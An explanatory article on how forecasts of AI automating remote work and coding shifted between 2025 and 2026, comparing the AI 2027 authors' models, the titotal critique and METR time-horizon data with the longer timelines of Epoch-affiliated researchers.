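# How Forecasts of Remote-Work Automation Changed Between 2025 and 2026: The AI 2027 Authors and Epoch-Affiliated Researchers

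## What did each camp forecast in spring 2025, and for which milestone?

Forecasts of remote-work automation are estimates of when artificial intelligence will be able to do the jobs that people do from a computer. In April 2025 two groups of forecasters published such estimates, or close equivalents, that were more than a decade apart. On 3 April Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which, during 2027, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Three weeks later Ege Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put the full automation of remote work about twenty years away.

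Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. His co-authors on AI 2027 were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them readable. Most of the group's forecast dates are Kokotajlo's or Lifland's. Brendan Halstead joined them for the later models. Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI and their economic effects.

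Remote work is a convenient benchmark for forecasts of automation because it doesn't involve robots. A remote employee receives and sends text, speech and images over a network, so software could in principle do the whole job. Forecasting the automation of warehouses or hospitals requires predicting the machinery as well. Remote work is also a large category. Erdil cited an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Both groups used the image of a remote worker to describe AI. Kokotajlo told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat to think of an AI agent as a virtual remote worker. Still, it is easy to confuse remote work with physical work. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Erdil that the models were almost there, Erdil objected that he couldn't ask the chatbot Claude to pick up a cup, and Patel had to remind him that they were talking about remote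 work.

### The 2023 dialogue

The clearest comparison between the two camps predates their spring 2025 forecasts. It comes from Oliver Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written conversation published on the discussion forum LessWrong in November 2023. Habryka asked Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Erdil, and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. Each gave a median, the year by which they thought this was as likely as not to have happened. Kokotajlo's median was four years away (about 2027), Cotra's was thirteen (about 2036), and Erdil's was forty (about 2063).

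All three were answering the same question, so the tenfold gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil cannot come from the wording.

Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model. They estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, lowered that amount to account for better algorithms, and worked out when somebody would have enough. Kokotajlo's estimate was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, partly because he expected that training mostly on short tasks, with a small addition of long ones, would be enough. Cotra noted that language models were poor at learning unfamiliar things on the fly, and that since 2020 she had kept expecting impressive lab results to turn into economic value sooner than they did. Kokotajlo said he could not see how ten years and 10,000 times more training computation could separate GPT-4 from a system that works like a remote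 OpenAI engineer thinking at ten times human speed. Cotra answered that a gap of about that size seemed right to her.

Erdil disagreed for a different reason. He gave even odds that, looking back in thirty years, he would judge a computation-based model of this kind to have captured all or most of what mattered. If the model was right, he said, he would end up agreeing with Cotra. His forecast was decades longer because of the other half of the odds, in which scaling up computation fails to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). He saw no other clear route to AGI, and he defaulted to long timescales for a technology that nobody has a concrete plan to build. The gap between thirteen years and forty therefore came mostly from how much each of them trusted the model, and a single benchmark score is unlikely to settle that. However, Habryka recorded that all three would have moved towards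 earlier dates in response to much better transfer learning, such as an AI that trains on one genre of video game and then picks up another very quickly.

### What each milestone means

By spring 2025 neither group was forecasting Habryka's question in its original form.

His wording, "able to replace", described a capability. AI can be able to do a job for years before employers hand it over, because firms have to rebuild their procedures and somebody has to supply the chips to run all the copies. Erdil's later phrase, full automation of remote work, means AI doing all or nearly all the work that people can do from a computer. It refers more to deployment than to capability, since he gauged how far off it was by the revenue the AI industry would have to earn.

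The AI 2027 authors started by forecasting when coding would be automated. Lifland, who specialised in the group's timelines, explained why to the podcast host Daniel Filan in August 2026, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said that once AI automates AI research, progress in everything else may speed up sharply, so forecasting later milestones requires forecasting coding automation first.

The AI 2027 authors' coding milestone in April 2025 was the superhuman coder (SC). *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a company as having an SC when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 100 such engineers would then have 3,000 agents, with the coding output of about 90,000 copies of its best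 engineer. The definition covers the coding tasks involved in AI research, in any researcher's speciality. It excludes choosing which experiments to run and all other computer work, so an AI could qualify even if it were very bad at accounting. A company would reach the milestone as soon as it had an SC internally, even if it never released it to the public.

In their later forecasts, the AI 2027 authors replaced the SC with the Automated Coder (AC), a somewhat lower bar whose definition omits the SC's figures for speed and price. A leading AI company has an AC once it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, even if it hasn't laid anyone off.

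For general ability they use Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what they now mean by AGI. In the AI Futures Project's early 2026 retrospective, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland traced his own and Kokotajlo's AGI medians back to 2018, treating TED-AI as the common meaning of AGI. He included Kokotajlo's 2023 answer to Habryka about remote jobs among these medians, so the group evidently regards the remote-jobs milestone and AGI as nearly the same event.

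The AI 2027 authors extrapolated towards these milestones using time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes, meaning that the model succeeded four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person that long. They added their own condition that the AI must work at least as quickly and cheaply as the human.

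### The dates of spring 2025

A forecast of an uncertain date is a spread of probabilities, which forecasters can summarise by its mode or its median. The modal year is the most likely one, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. In AI forecasts, the median is usually later than the mode, because the event cannot happen in the past but might take decades. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 12% to 2028 and 8% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years. The modal year is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029.

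The AI 2027 authors use "all-things-considered forecast" to mean their final estimate, after adjusting their model's output for what it leaves out. The two variants of Lifland's timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the SC. He settled on 2030, two or three years later, because the framework might be poor or might miss something and because other ways of estimating suggested later dates. He then added one year to get from the SC to AGI.

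Erdil stated a date three times within about a month. He did so first in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast Epoch released on 28 March, in which he and Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch, compared their timelines. He gave a date again when Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, and a third time in his essay of 26 April.

| Forecaster | Date stated | Milestone | Median | Source |
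|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | AI Futures Project |
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder (SC) | 2030 | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| Lifland | April 2025 | AGI | 2031 | AI Futures Project |
| Barnett | 28 March 2025 | AI capable enough to allow economic growth of 30% a year | 10 to 15 years, perhaps less | Erdil and Barnett |
| Erdil | 28 March 2025 | AI able to do any job that people could in principle do remotely | About 30 years (about 2055) | Erdil and Barnett |
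| Erdil | Spring 2025 | Drop-in remote worker, able to do everything people can do remotely | Around 2045 | Patel |
| Besiroglu | Spring 2025 | The same drop-in remote worker | About five years, or 20%, sooner than Erdil | Patel |
| Erdil | 26 April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years (about 2045), with about 30% within ten years | Erdil |

The two sides are further apart in their medians than in their full distributions. Lifland's 80% interval for the SC ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, so he thought coding automation alone might take as long as Erdil expected for all remote work. Erdil gave full automation by 2035 a nearly one in three chance. Lifland and Jurkovic also made their SC dates conditional on no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains.

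### A scenario set before its authors' medians

When *AI 2027* appeared, its authors' medians for the SC ranged from 2028 to 2030, all later than the year in the title, and their modal years ranged from 2027 to 2028. Kokotajlo's AGI median was 2027 from December 2022 through the first drafts of the scenario, and he moved it to 2028 in February 2025. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the scenario kept its original timeline because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it would have been annoying.

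*Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, called the title very odd for people whose SC medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033. A reply pointed out that all those forecasters had a modal year of roughly 2027, and that two of the three medians came from people who had not written the scenario. The 2028 median came from Nikola Jurkovic, Lifland's co-author on the timelines forecast, and the 2033 median was an aggregate from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch. The defence is statistically sound, but most readers remember a title better than a distribution, and Kokotajlo and colleagues did not add a note about modes and medians to the scenario's opening page until November 2025.

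In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain has its superhuman coder by March 2027. The remote worker arrives four months later, in a chapter headed "July 2027: The Cheap Remote Worker". OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as its best internal model and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers. Almost every white-collar profession faces several credible startups that promise to disrupt it, but this is still far from having no human work left. July 2027 is therefore the scenario's date for a remote worker that anyone can buy, and Erdil's milestone would come some time later.

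### Erdil's number and the rest of Epoch

Erdil's forecast varied during spring 2025. In the March podcast he said he had come down from forty years to about thirty, and that the most informative evidence was the revenue of the leading AI companies, which had grown faster than he expected. Within a month he was saying 2045, about twenty years away. His milestone was also stricter than the one in the 2023 dialogue. Habryka had asked about 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, while Erdil now meant any job that a person could in principle do remotely, whether or not anyone does. When Besiroglu asked in the Patel interview whether the AI worker had to do most things or literally everything, Erdil chose literally everything. A stricter milestone should push the date later, but his moved ten years earlier. Patel was imprecise too. After hearing "around 2045," he asked why it should take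 another thirty years. Probably the spoken numbers were rough and the essay, in which Erdil works out the figure, deserves the most weight.

The Epoch-affiliated forecasters share a background and a habit of looking at economic data, but their forecasts were their own and differed widely. Erdil wrote in the essay that many others at Epoch had much shorter timelines than his twenty years. Barnett thought Erdil's timelines were the most conservative on the staff and his own were at or near the other end. Asked when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running, Erdil said in about 35 years and Barnett said in ten to fifteen. Barnett added that even he was more conservative than Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was then talking about 2026 or 2027.

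Erdil was already leaving Epoch when the essay came out. On 23 April, Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Besiroglu had launched a startup called Mechanize the week before, and that Erdil and Barnett were joining him. Barnett had left Epoch by then, and the other two planned to stay for another month or so. Mechanize aims to automate all work, and described its market as all wages worldwide, around $60 trillion a year. Besiroglu said it would start with white-collar work and leave manual labour, which needs robots, for later.

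Mechanize's launch angered people who had considered Epoch a neutral observer. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, and a user on X took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had contributed directly to the development of frontier systems. Even so, the founders' dates are hard to read as a sales pitch. A startup seeking investment has some reason to promise early results, but Erdil was telling Patel, who had invested in Mechanize, to expect the finished product around 2045.

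## Why did the AI 2027 authors push their dates back during 2025?

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Part of the change came from events during the year, but much of it came from correcting mistakes and simplifications in the group's forecasting models. Outsiders found some of these problems.

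### Time horizon extension

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models to forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder (SC). In the simpler one, time horizon extension, they started with the length of tasks AI could already handle and calculated when it would be long enough for an SC.

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and used their judgement to decide how long the horizon had to become. Lifland thought an AI that could fairly consistently do six-month tasks could automate large coding projects. But METR's test tasks come with better feedback than real work, and the people METR timed to measure the tasks' length weren't always experts and didn't know the code beforehand. To allow for this, he set the requirement at ten years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. Both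 counted working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

Lifland and Jurkovic then chose a doubling time of 4.5 months. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every three and a half months from 2024 onwards, though the faster rate was based on few data points. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes a little over 16 doublings, so at a steady 4.5 months each, Lifland's requirement was about six years away.

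Lifland gave this steady, exponential growth a probability of only 45%. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. Under superexponential growth, the same 16 doublings take about three years. One argument for it was that doublings had recently become faster. Another was that, for a person, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

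Three adjustments followed. Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough to count as an SC, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released. The third adjustment, which caused most of the later problems, was for AI speeding up AI research before the SC arrives. Lifland estimated that an SC would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and the simulation raised the multiplier gradually from about 1.1 in 2025 to that level. The multiplier applied only to algorithmic progress, which the simulation treated as half of AI progress, and not to the other half, which came from adding computing power.

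They then ran the simulation many times, drawing the uncertain quantities from their ranges each time, and took the median arrival date. Lifland's median was August 2027. Jurkovic's was also in 2027, although his required horizon was about eighty times shorter. The exact length of the required horizon affects the arrival date much less when later doublings are very fast.

### Benchmarks and gaps

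Lifland put significantly more weight on the second model. It begins with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research-engineering tasks such as making code run faster. The median human scored 0.66 in eight hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored roughly 0.6 when it could submit its best attempt out of many. Lifland and Jurkovic treated the benchmark as saturated once AI scored 1.5, about what the best human could achieve. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past top scores, and it reached 1.5 in 2026.

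An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still fall short of a superhuman coder, so they listed the remaining gaps and guessed how long each would take to close. They ordered the gaps so that each milestone was strictly harder than the one before, which let them add up the times. FutureSearch's forecasters made their own guesses. The figures are medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap still to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
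|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulation shortened these times to account for faster research, so the same framework gave median SC dates of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. The forecasters disagreed most about working without ready-made tests. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs 3.4 times, which suggests that the agents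 relied on feedback that real projects rarely offer.

In February 2025, Kokotajlo changed his AGI median from 2027 to 2028. He said the main reason was the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, which had not yet been published. He added that he was probably receptive to it because of events like the pretraining slowdown, meaning the disappointing gains from training ever larger models.

Lifland put his SC median at 2030 because of general doubts about the framework. The FutureSearch forecasters had more concrete reasons for moving theirs from 2032 to 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, they cited government intervention or geopolitical trouble, stumbles by the leading companies, and the possibility that those companies wouldn't fully prioritise building an SC.

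### The first corrections

Lifland revised both models on 7 May 2025, about a month after publication. He credited Peter Johnson, an outside reader, with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. The time horizon model's median moved 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks and gaps model's median moved 15 months later, from December 2028 to March 2030.

Most of this delay came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in research. The April version had assumed a path for the research multiplier. In the May version, Lifland modelled the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, combined them into a quantity of research effort, and assumed that each doubling of total effort brings the same amount of progress. This change added 13 months to the time horizon model and 8 months to the benchmarks and gaps model. He also stopped deciding at random,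 at the start of the simulation, whether growth would be superexponential, and instead made it more likely as horizons lengthen. That added 5 months to the time horizon model and subtracted 1 month from benchmarks and gaps.

These changes improved the arithmetic and assumptions of a month-old forecasting model. None of them came from a new AI system or benchmark score.

### titotal's critique

On 19 June titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a much longer attack, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Most of it concerned the April versions, because titotal wrote it before Lifland's revision appeared on the website.

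The central target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the times form a geometric series (4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on). The total gets closer and closer to 45 months as doublings are added, but never exceeds it. Written as a formula, the horizon after *t* months is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)),

where H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the 10% reduction. The exponent is negative, about −6.6, so the horizon becomes infinite when *t* reaches T₀/α, which is 45 months. The starting horizon has no effect on that date. A Reddit user tried replacing the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most common arrival date for the SC was still the middle of 2026, although the median slipped to 2035.

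Lifland responded to this kind of test by arguing that anyone who drastically cuts the starting horizon should also lower the probability that growth is already superexponential, because the arguments for superexponential growth are stronger for long tasks. That's a fair reply to the nanosecond example, but it means the forecast depends heavily on a judgement about the horizon at which growth becomes superexponential, which the data don't settle.

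titotal showed how little they settle. METR's series then had eleven data points. Two different curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted those points about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other reached a horizon of a few months. The April models had many more parameters than that, and titotal argued that extra complexity made them worse because nobody could check most of it.

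A second criticism came from running the simulation backwards. If the research multiplier follows the April formula, AI progress in 2025 should have been about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. A programming error caused the mismatch. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, which is AI's contribution, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Since algorithms account for half of progress, overall progress at that stage ran about twice as fast as in 2024 instead of about 1.4 times as fast. The error made the SC arrive nine months too early in the simulation.

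Some of titotal's other complaints were about presentation. The S-shaped fit to RE-Bench scores wasn't used in the simulation, which relied on dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A graph Kokotajlo and Alexander had circulated as the AI 2027 trend didn't come from either model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the models used 10%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for pointing out the mistakes. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, that they had combined the RE-Bench and time horizon parts badly, and that one of their arguments for superexponential growth didn't work. In their first reply, they wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly change their overall median. Lifland later edited the reply to say that a significant change was plausible.

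The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gave a fuller account later in 2025. Fixing all the problems that titotal and Johnson had found, along with some smaller ones the group had noticed itself, moved Lifland's time horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Changes to the treatment of research speed-ups accounted for roughly 22 of the 27 months, with 13 from the diminishing returns in May and nine from the bug. The superexponential curve, which had drawn most of the criticism, accounted for very little of the change.

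The AI Futures Project defended that curve, saying it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. It offered two arguments. First, METR measures a task by how long it takes a human, so an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of computing can produce such an AI, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Second, very long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, whereas short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge. An AI that can manage a 1,000-year project should therefore need little improvement to manage a 2,000-year one.

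If AI will eventually surpass people at everything, the time-horizon trend has to bend upwards at some point. This seems right, but it doesn't establish that the bend starts at 15 minutes or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. In the discussion that followed, titotal raised a related problem. With the April parameters, AI would go from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, even without help from AIs doing research, and it's unclear what could improve so much in five weeks of ordinary development.

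The two sides also disagreed about when to rely on such a model. titotal wanted strong theory or a good match with past data before anyone made decisions based on a forecast, and declined to offer an alternative. The AI Futures Project answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who decides to go to law school, for instance, is assuming that AI won't make the degree worthless before it pays off. The group thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the scrutiny but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

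Some readers also worried that the authors had chosen the parameters to support dates they already believed. Lifland replied that he had tried not to do this but probably had done so to some extent, and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. His reply suggests treating the April models as a check on whether 2027 was plausible, and giving much less weight to the exact month they produced.

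### How the medians moved

The AI Futures Project later published a record of both men's median AGI forecasts, with the date of each. These are all-things-considered forecasts, so they can differ from the models' results.

| Date | Forecaster | AGI median | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument (from February) |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | The two April models, adjusted for their weaknesses |
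| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to the timelines model, and "downlift" |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Ryan Greenblatt after a conversation |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | About 2030 | Events going somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Intermediate results of the new AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | None |
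| January 2026 | Lifland | January 2035 | The finished model, with his own adjustments |

Downlift, the opposite of uplift, is when AI assistance slows people down. The evidence for it was a randomized trial that METR published in July 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects, collected 246 real tasks from those projects, and randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

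The result bears directly on the April models, which assumed that AI was already speeding up research slightly. If AI was slowing skilled programmers down, the feedback loop that shortens the forecast would begin later. The trial also cast doubt on people's impressions of how much AI was helping them, which are an easy source of evidence for anyone inside an AI company. However, 16 people working on code they knew very well are a small and unusual sample, and the tools dated from early 2025. Lifland didn't say how much of his two-year move in July came from the trial and how much from the corrected model.

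Kokotajlo's reasons were less technical. In August he recommended the view of Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saying he agreed with its direction but had somewhat different numbers. By November he was saying "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", because events seemed to be moving more slowly than in the scenario.

The new models of late 2025 gave some support to this. A commenter on *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the LessWrong copy of the group's reply, recalled that somebody had added OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the AI 2027 graph, and that Kokotajlo had said a return to the older trend of doubling every seven months was likely. This account is second-hand. The graph is also of the kind that titotal had criticised, so a point below the line is better evidence about the pace of the scenario than about the April models.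 The commenter also thought that the next few models might restore the faster trend, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland were revising their dates again, this time towards earlier ones.

### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December 2025 the group replaced both April models with the AI Futures Model. It covers the whole path from present AI to superintelligence and uses the Automated Coder (AC) as its coding milestone.

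The model uses effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a company trains with twice as much computing power and its algorithms make each unit twice as useful, effective compute quadruples. The model then converts effective compute into a time horizon for coding. In April, the time horizon depended on the calendar instead, and each doubling took a certain number of months. Now, if spending on computing power slows down, time horizons grow more slowly too.

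The AC arrives when the horizon reaches a required length. The AI Futures Project counts a task as a success only if the AI finishes it as quickly as the median person at the company who does similar work, using no more than a proportionate share of the computing power set aside for automation. For a task that occupies 1% of the human coders, the AI can use 1% of that computing power. Without this limit, a company could achieve a long horizon by spending enormous sums on each task.

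Long before that point, AI does some of the coding, which creates a feedback loop. The model adds AI coding labour to human coding labour and combines the total with the computing power available for experiments and with research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Together these determine how quickly algorithms improve. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which lengthens the horizon and automates more of the coding. Two things slow this loop. Ideas get harder to find as research goes on, and even a team with unlimited programmers has to wait for its experiments to run. After the AC, further progress depends more on automating research taste.

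The new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had, even though the Automated Coder (AC) is a somewhat less demanding milestone than the Superhuman Coder (SC). The group attributed much of the difference to smaller research speed-ups before coding is fully automated. In April the forecasters had assumed a speed-up for the point of full automation and interpolated towards it. The new model instead calculates the speed-up from the available labour and computing power, which gives a lower figure while people still do part of the coding.

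This continued the shift of May and June, when Johnson's suggestions and titotal's bug had shrunk the same component and together pushed the time horizon model's dates back by more than two years. Meanwhile, the group had become more confident in superexponential growth, which on its own would have brought the dates forward.

Lifland adjusted the new model's output. His median for the AC was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AGI was January 2035, a year and a half earlier than the model's median of about mid-2036. He thought the model underestimated the speed of progress after coding automation, because it leaves out AI's help in designing better hardware and the automation of the wider economy.

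New facts about AI probably account for less than half of Lifland's delay. He attributed the two years he added in November entirely to the new forecasting model, and the two he added in July partly to corrections of the old one. The only observation he named was the METR trial. New facts seem to have mattered more to Kokotajlo, who in November pointed to events lagging behind the scenario. But his first change, in February 2025, came mainly from an argument about benchmarks, and he explained the August one only by endorsing someone else's reasoning. The record doesn't support a more precise split for either of them.

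Much of the move to later dates in 2025 came from changes in modelling, so it is weak evidence that AI itself had slowed down. This isn't necessarily a criticism of the revisions, since finding an error in a calculation is a good reason to change its answer.

### The press reports of a delay

News outlets covered the new model in the weeks after its release. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, the Daily Mirror, the Washington Post and Inc. magazine ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project responded with a list of errors in the coverage.

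Some of the articles implied that the authors had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. Several also compared the old most likely year with a newer median. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI in April 2025 was 2027, and his median in January 2026 was December 2030, so comparing the two gives a delay of nearly four years. His median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

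Comparing the mode of one forecast with the median of another can be misleading, as Lifland's May revision shows. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the most likely year (the mode) was 2027 before the revision, and afterwards 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely. The median moved 15 months later, to March 2030. Lengthening the tail of a distribution moves the median but has little effect on the mode. A journalist who compared the old mode with the new median would have reported a delay of about three years, although the most likely year had hardly changed.

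The new number in most of the articles came from the model's website, which displayed the result of a single run with every parameter at its median value. That wasn't a median forecast either, since it can differ considerably from the median of many runs with varying parameters. The default settings were Lifland's, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Lifland's dates were several years later than Kokotajlo's, so Kokotajlo appeared to have changed his mind far more than he had.

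The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new modes very prominently. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters. The newspapers still had a real delay to report. On a like-for-like comparison, Lifland's median date for AGI had moved back by about three and a half years, a year more than Kokotajlo's.

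## Why did they bring the dates forward again in 2026?

Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their forecast dates closer three times in 2026. They made the April change mostly because of METR's time horizons. In August, they and Halstead rebuilt the forecasting method, which moved the dates a few months closer. In November, after METR had spent eleven weeks studying research inside Anthropic, they concluded that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027 after all.

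| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The SAR is a harder milestone than the AC. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

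Many programmers had changed their minds about AI before any of these updates. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Rob Wiblin attributed the change to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. As far as he could see, nobody had solved the problems that were supposed to hold agents back, such as learning continually on the job. He credited more data and computing power with making each step of their work more reliable, until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself.

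### The April update

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also moved their medians for TED-AI, the group's definition of AGI, about a year and a half earlier.

They listed four causes. METR had revised its test suite. Results had come in for the new models Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years of work to one.

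These causes overlap, because the revised suite and the new models both contributed to the shorter doubling time. METR had published the revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, after adding tasks that take people longer and removing flawed ones. Some of the steeper trend therefore came from measuring existing models better. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* summarised the trend as growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

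| Model | Released | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values for the first four models come from METR's January table. In March, METR corrected its modelling assumptions, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In May, it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

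The growth rate also depends on where the trend line starts. In the January table, horizons doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, every 131 days from 2023 and about every 196 days from 2019. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 4 months (about 122 days) and Lifland chose 4.5 months (about 137 days), both slower than METR's 89-day figure. One reason to choose a slower rate is the prediction in *METR Time Horizons* that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

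A 50% success rate is also far too low for a model to replace a worker. For tasks at a model's 50% horizon, Wiblin reported, METR's rule of thumb is that the model always completes a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, however many times it tries. A company would still need its engineers for that last third, which is one reason the forecasters use the 80% horizon and require it to be so long.

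Kokotajlo said he lowered his requirement because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Unlike the faster trend, this change reflected a new judgement about how capable a model with a given METR score is in practice. The update lists no such change for Lifland, though his median moved by a similar amount.

The group also cited other supporting evidence, including the rapid growth in sales of Anthropic's coding agent. Researchers they respected at AI companies were still predicting automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gave these predictions little weight, but argued that they were at least weak evidence for an AC by 2029, because there would be good reason to doubt that date if nobody at the companies thought it was possible.

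### How much each change contributed

A simplified calculation illustrates the relative size of the changes to Kokotajlo's inputs, but it leaves out most of the AI Futures Model.

If the best AI has an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 and a working year is 2,000 hours, a three-year requirement is 6,000 hours, or 4,000 times the starting horizon. Reaching it takes about 12 doublings. A one-year requirement takes about 10.4.

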